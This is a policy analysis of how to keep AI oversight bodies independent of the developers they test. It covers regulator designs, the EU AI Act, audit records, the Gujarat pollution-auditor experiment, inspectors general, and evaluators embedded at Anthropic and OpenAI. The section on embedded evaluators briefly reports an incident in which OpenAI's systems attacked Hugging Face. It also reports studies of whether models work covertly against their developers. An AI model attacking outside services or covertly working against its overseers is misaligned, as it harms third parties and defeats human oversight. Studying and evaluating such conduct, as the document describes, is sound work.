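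To keep oversight separate from political direction, testers could sign and file their finding before any political office sees it. The agency would then record every later instruction with a name and a date, so that outside auditors could compare the filed finding and the instructions with the published version.

### Three designs for an AI overseer

Proposals for sturdier oversight differ on who should do it. Some call for a protected public regulator, others for government-licensed private regulators, and others for building expertise inside existing agencies. The four questions for judging a developer's offer of help also apply to these proposals.

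| Question | Protected public regulator | Licensed private regulators | Experts in existing agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the developer gain? | Little from a compulsory levy, more if staff hope for jobs | A customer's influence over the firm that judges it | Influence over several teams, each with a narrow role |
| What does the office decide? | Tests and rules, with no purchasing or promotion | Whether the developer meets the government's goals | How one sector may use AI, often alongside other duties |
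| How much discretion does it have? | Wide, unless the law fixes the tests and requires publication | Wide, since each firm designs its own methods | Narrower, because older laws already set limits |
| Could the government get the help elsewhere? | Partly, from universities and private laboratories | Yes, from a public regulator with enough money | With difficulty, because each agency needs scarce specialists |

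#### A public regulator

A public regulator needs money that neither the industry nor a minister can easily take away. Lawmakers can fund it through an annual appropriation, as Congress does for CAISSI, but they can also leave the amount flat for years. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored H.R. 9363, told the July hearing that the centre would need close to $100 million a year. He had withdrawn an amendment for that amount, and according to Transformer, House rules capped what the bill could authorise at $20 million.

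A levy is much safer than free staff or model credits because the law requires developers to pay, so a developer can't threaten to stop. But a badly designed levy can still give the agency a reason to avoid harsh findings. Suppose the example agency raises its $10 million as a fixed percentage of developers' revenue, and A pays half. If a harsh finding halves A's sales, the agency could lose up to $2.5 million, or a quarter of its budget. The legislature can remove that incentive by setting the total first and then dividing it among the developers.

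The regulator also needs to be in a suitable department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISSI from Commerce to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, according to Transformer. The Pentagon is a large buyer of AI, so moving CAISSI there would replace Commerce's promotion conflict with a purchasing conflict. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and a testing office there would have to stay separate from that agreement.

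#### Private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures can't turn broad aims into technical rules fast enough, and that letting industry write the standards leaves moral and political choices to people no one elected. Under their plan, the government would set the required results, such as a low accident rate, and would license private regulators and check their work. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators, and competition among them would encourage them to invent better ways of testing.

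Clark works at Anthropic, which could be a customer of such a regulator. A legislator should know this, although it doesn't make the argument wrong.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers that voluntarily accept private oversight from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. According to Transformer, a draft American bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

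The main danger is that developers will choose the gentlest regulator. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status in 2007 to move to a different federal regulator, after its existing regulators began to examine its property appraisals and loans more closely. A private regulator that charges four developers equally would lose 25 percent of its income if one left. With 20 customers, it would lose only 5 percent. AI has few large developers, so each would have a lot of power over its regulator.

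Both proposals anticipate this. Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the regulators against its own goals, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But the government would need skilled testers to tell a good private regulator from a lenient one, and the shortage of such testers is a major reason for proposing private regulators. A simpler protection would be for the government to assign a regulator to each developer and set the fee. But that would remove most of the competition for customers, which would reduce the pressure to innovate that Hadfield and Clark want.

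#### Existing agencies

British ministers have favoured leaving most AI regulation to existing sector regulators. A car safety agency knows far more about braking distances than an AI regulator would, and it has powers it can use now. It also deals with many companies, so a single AI developer usually matters less to it.

Staffing is harder because ten agencies that each hire five AI specialists need 50 in total, more than the whole staff of the example agency. Agencies that can't find five would be tempted to borrow them from developers. Oversight by sector also leaves a gap, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous before anyone installs it in a car or a hospital, and testing it may not be any sector regulator's job.

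A public regulator seems better suited to testing unreleased models than private laboratories or existing agencies, because developers can't choose a different tester and the government can keep the regulator separate from purchasing and promotion. Private laboratories could still run fixed tests that the regulator assigns and pays for. Existing agencies are better placed to decide whether a particular use is safe.

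### Independence duties in the EU AI Act

European law requires national AI authorities to be independent but lets governments choose how to structure them. Under Article 70 of the AI Act, each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI products, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that check some high-risk systems before sale. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments must give them adequate money, equipment and expert staff.

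Article 28 is stricter about notifying authorities. The officials who assess a private body can't also decide whether to approve it, and the authority can't sell consultancy or offer the checks that those bodies perform.

The general duty in Article 70 of the EU's AI Act is weaker than its counterpart in EU data protection law, which requires "complete independence", forbids supervisors to take instructions from anyone and requires a separate public budget for each authority. Article 70 does not ban instructions. A government could probably put its AI authority inside an economics ministry, as long as the authority acted impartially in practice. Outsiders would find that impartiality much harder to check than a budget or a reporting line.

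Article 70 also covers only national authorities, not the AI Office. The Office is part of the European Commission, which funds AI development and encourages companies to use the technology. About half of the Office's staff work on regulation, compliance or safety, and some of the others support AI research and its use in industry. Separate teams handle oversight and promotion under the same leadership, and a serious finding against a European developer could be awkward for the Commission's industrial plans.

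## Auditing the arrangement and enforcing its terms

A recusal, a ban on training or a separate budget protects the public only if someone can check whether people complied. The people inside the arrangement are poorly suited to checking because the engineer on leave from developer A wants to go back there, and a failed recusal would embarrass the example agency's director. Someone from outside has to do it, and they need records to work from.

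### What the records should show

An auditor should be able to pick any finding and reconstruct how the agency reached it. The hypothetical agency could make this possible by keeping six records, each with a date for its first review and an owner responsible for keeping it complete.

| Record | What it should show | Owner | First review |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Who came from a developer, when, and with what duties and system access | Head of personnel | 31 March 2027 |
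| Interests | Shares, job talks, family ties and waivers, with dates | Ethics official | 31 March 2027 |
| Matters | Who worked on each matter and who stepped aside | Deputy director | 31 January 2027 |
| Models | Which model and version helped with which document, and its latest name-swap test | Records manager | 31 March 2027 |
| Data | What each side sent, who opened it and when the recipient deleted it | Data custodian | 31 January 2027 |
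| Findings | The text before the developer saw it, the developer's comments, each later change and who approved it | Head of testing | Before the first report comes out |

The deputy director is responsible for the record of matters because the head of operations decides which tasks the engineer gets and shouldn't be the only person checking those decisions. If the agency keeps recusal records and access logs, it already has much of the rest.

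The record of findings is the one agencies are most likely to lack. Suppose testers file a finding that A's model completed 60 of 100 cyberattack tasks, above the danger threshold of 50. A then reads the draft report, and the published version gives a score of 48. A may have pointed out that the testers had left the answers to some tasks where the model could find them, and a repeat test produced the lower score. Or the director may have changed the number after a phone call. The published report would look the same in both cases.

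METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has shown one way to do this. It reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, then updated its review when it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR published both versions of its review, each with an appendix on the differences between them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Good records are no use if the auditor has a reason to overlook what is in them. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left about half under the old system, chosen at random, and changed four things for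 the others:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, and the plant paid nothing directly.
3. A separate team went back to a random fifth of the auditors' readings and measured again. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

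Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was really emitting. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59 percent.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Many of them worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from choosing better auditors.

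The plants also cut their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and much of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator could fine serious polluters or shut them down.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all the changes together. A government that copied only the random assignment and let companies keep paying their auditors might get a much smaller benefit.

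### Which parts would work for AI

The central pool would be easy to apply here. Four developers could pay a levy into a fund, and the agency could pay outside laboratories from it. A laboratory could then bill for its work without worrying about what A thought of its last report.

Back-checks may be easier for AI than for chimney emissions. Emissions vary from day to day, so a second visit never measures quite the same thing, but an agency can keep a fixed version of a model and have a second laboratory repeat the test. That laboratory would need the same instructions and tools as the first, and the agency would have to allow for some random variation in the model's answers. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it would also have to give the second laboratory access.

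Random assignment is harder because few organisations can test the most advanced models. Suppose the example agency finds five suitable laboratories, but one sells services to A and another employs A's former head of safety. Excluding both would leave three laboratories in the random draw for A's model, and A could soon get to know all of them.

Duflo and colleagues also had a legal limit on emissions and an instrument to measure them. There is no agreed numerical limit on how deceptive a model may be, so two honest laboratories could disagree. The agency would have to start by back-checking tests that have clear scores.

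The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Plants in Gujarat faced a regulator that could act on an honest report. The American and British AI testing bodies can't stop a release, so a developer could receive an honest report and do nothing. The European Commission can impose fines, which makes it a closer match to Gujarat's regulator.

An agency director who chooses and pays the auditor of the agency's conflicts of interest is in the same position as a plant owner under Gujarat's old system. Someone outside the agency should appoint the auditor.

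### Who can audit an American agency

Inspectors general are the auditors closest to the agencies. Each works inside a department and can read its files and subpoena documents from companies. The Commerce Department's inspector general could therefore ask for a developer's records as well as those of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

The president can remove inspectors general, which weakens them as a check. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general. The dismissals may make other inspectors general hesitate to investigate White House allies.

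The GAO works for Congress, so the president can't easily dismiss its staff. It has a legal right to agencies' records but little power to enforce it. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of an energy task force that had met with industry. The judge dismissed the case because the GAO hadn't shown an injury that a court could remedy, and the GAO didn't appeal.

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) reviews the financial disclosures of senior officials, including cabinet members, but leaves criminal investigations to others. Trump removed its director, David Huitema, in February 2025, about two months into a five-year term. He then made Doug Collins acting head, and Collins ran the office for a time while also serving in the cabinet as Secretary of Veterans Affairs.

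Courts can order an agency to produce documents or redo a decision, but only after someone sues. A company that lost a contract to A has a clear injury to sue over, but a citizen who thinks A's engineer softened a safety report usually doesn't. Anyone can sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act, though the government may withhold trade secrets and classified material.

Britain's National Audit Office has a statutory right to see departments' documents, and it reports to Parliament. The European Ombudsman can investigate complaints about the Commission, including its AI Office, but can't force the Commission to follow a recommendation.

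### Counting the people who worked for DOGE

Without full access, an auditor can struggle to establish even basic facts. In August 2026 the GAO tried to count how many people had worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. *How many worked for DOGE?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the GAO had found at least 206, but that many agencies wouldn't supply data.

The figure of 206 is a minimum, so nobody can use it to work out what share of DOGE's staff had a conflict of interest. If 20 people owned shares in companies they dealt with, that would be nearly 10 percent of 206 but 5 percent of 400. An auditor also can't ask for the disclosure form of someone whose name isn't on the list.

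The GAO had the same trouble when it audited DOGE's access to data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs were the two agencies that didn't engage with the audit at all, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

That audit ran from March 2025 to September 2026. DOGE's temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, as the GAO notes, nearly three months before the report came out. Even with full cooperation, much of the audit's findings would have come too late to change what the teams did.

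An agency that accepts a developer's staff can avoid delaying an audit by giving the auditor a list of their names on the first day. The secondment agreement could also say that access to the agency's systems stops if the agency hasn't answered an auditor's request within, say, 30 days. The people who wanted the access would then have a reason to help, because they would lose it if the agency took too long.

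### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. This is the reverse of seconding a developer's staff to an agency, but the evaluators still depend on the company for facts. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

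On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four assessors.

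| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | No veto, but Anthropic can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; nothing public about internal-only models |
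| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and its monitoring | Two planned assessments |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some lessons |

#### Rights to publish

A company can redact most of an auditor's evidence without vetoing its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

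Under its older terms, Anthropic could veto METR's work as well as redact it. Yet it cut nothing from METR's review of its August risk report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review drew only on the risk report, so METR had less confidential information to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. A more useful measure is whether the evaluator can say that something is missing and how much it mattered.

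Access to private documents can still be valuable when the public sees little of them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that mark, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number but left out the doubt, which nobody outside could have known about.

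OpenAI's assessors have tighter limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, which can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

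Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and couldn't read OpenAI's internal messages. She also thought only two of the four could really talk to employees. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

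The criticism of OpenAI's promise seems right, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. But Transluce negotiated a useful protection. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. An agency could adopt that term as written.

#### Money and dependence

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR's policy in 2025 was to accept no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepted free access to models. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

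Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but a company that OpenAI might still buy has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

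An evaluator can also depend on a company without taking its money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any of which could have withdrawn without the public being told. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.

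*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the final terms, and METR has since told the public how much evidence Anthropic removed, which a captive auditor probably wouldn't do. But the point about ending access still holds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the plan to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't end its supervisors' access. Evaluators like METR can give an overseer useful evidence but can't take the overseer's place.

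### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

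In early December the first deadline was more than three weeks away. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. If so, a company can comply with the accord by using auditors that it picked and whose limits it approved.

Another problem is that the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first each company and its auditor may have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will reproduce the system that failed in Gujarat. The White House could avoid this by approving a list of auditors, randomly assigning each company one without a conflict, and paying the auditors from a common fund.

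These auditors will check companies. They won't tell the public whether an official who negotiated the accord owned shares in one of the six companies, or whether a secondee helped write the standards. An inspector general would still have to investigate both questions.

### A testing process that outsiders can't read

The government's new process for testing models is harder to audit than the companies are. In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) reported on 7 August that many details of the process remained confidential, although it could influence how advanced AI is developed and used.

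The records that the government has withheld include the names of the partners who may use a model before its release. Early access could be worth a lot to a security company, so an auditor should check whether anyone who chose the partners had an interest in one of them. Outsiders can't check this without the names.

An inspector general whose staff have security clearances could compare the full list of partners with the officials' disclosure forms. The inspector could then publish how many partners there were, how many officials had an interest in one, and what those officials did about it. Publishing this would not reveal a customer's name or a way to attack a model.

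### Sanctions and why prosecutors rarely use them

Violating Section 208, the American criminal law on conflicts of interest, is punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation was wilful. The Justice Department can instead sue for a statutory civil penalty of up to $50,000 for each violation or the amount of the improper payment, whichever is greater.

Conflicts of interest do sometimes lead to convictions. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force purchasing official, discussed a job with Boeing while negotiating a multibillion-dollar deal with the company for tanker aircraft. She pleaded guilty in 2004 and was sentenced to nine months in prison. Boeing's former chief financial officer, who had recruited her, was sentenced to four months.

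Cases under the conflict-of-interest laws are rare. OGE asks federal prosecutors about them each year, and its surveys have generally described about a dozen or fewer, in a civilian workforce of around two million. Many breaches may be minor, and others never come to light, so the number of cases doesn't measure how often officials break the law.

The law explains some of this, because prosecutors have to prove every part of the Section 208 test and that the official knew about the financial interest. They could prove this about Druyun's job talks. An remark by an engineer at the next desk that a strange result is "probably a software fault" would be very hard to prosecute, especially if no one wrote it down. An official who followed an ethics lawyer's advice has a good defence, even if the advice was wrong. The Justice Department also answers to the same president as the officials it would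 be prosecuting.

A fine that is rarely imposed has to be very large to deter people. Suppose the engineer from A could raise the value of a $600,000 share award by 5 percent, or $30,000, by softening a finding. A $50,000 fine would outweigh that gain only if the engineer expected a more than 60 percent chance of paying it. At a more realistic 1 percent, the expected fine is $500. Most people would also fear prison or disgrace, and many would never consider softening a finding, but an agency shouldn't rely on the fine.

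Smaller penalties may work better if the agency applies them every time. The example agency could take the engineer off a matter the same day, end the secondment after a second breach, and have other staff repeat any work the engineer worked on. Repeating the work matters most to the public, because punishing the engineer alone would not correct the softened finding.

The government can also refuse to honour a contract tainted by a conflict of interest. In the 1950s Adolphe Wenzell, an executive at the investment bank First Boston, advised the Budget Bureau part-time on a plan for a private power plant that would supply the Atomic Energy Commission. He kept his salary at the bank, which was likely to arrange the plant's financing. The government later cancelled the contract, and the power company sued. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the government didn't have to pay the roughly $1.9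 million a lower court had awarded the company, even though no court had convicted Wenzell of anything.

That ruling gives developers a reason to police their own secondees, at least when they could lose a contract. Under a voluntary testing agreement, the agency has less to withhold, and a developer that dislikes a penalty can leave. The agency should therefore state in the agreement that it will announce any withdrawal and the reasons for it. METR's pilot let companies leave silently, which may have been necessary to get four of them to take part.

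### Objections about cost and secrecy

Filling in the records and repeating a sample of reviews would cost the example agency about $96,000 a year, or roughly 1 percent of a $10 million budget, if a specialist costs $250,000 a year and works 220 days. A small agency may object that it can't spare testers to fill in records, but an hour for each of its 100 matters a year would take about 12 working days in all. If reviewing all 100 matters takes 360 days, having someone else review a random fifth again would take about 72 more.

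That is affordable, though repeating the laboratory tests as well as the reviews would cost more. An agency that can't manage it could back-check only the matters where a finding changed after the developer saw it. But this would miss any result an engineer softened before anyone filed it, so a few checks should still be random.

Developers' stronger objection is that every auditor is another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses.

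Evaluators can reduce this risk without giving up access. METR (2026) separately describes how it protects confidential information. Its staff mark documents and message channels with one of six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and new staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews.

Someone auditing an agency's conflicts of interest can usually tell from names, dates, shareholdings and file versions whether the engineer was involved in a test of A's model, and never has to use the model. If the wording of a finding is secret, the agency can give an inspector general a sealed copy before the developer sees the draft. The auditor would open it only if someone disputed a later change.
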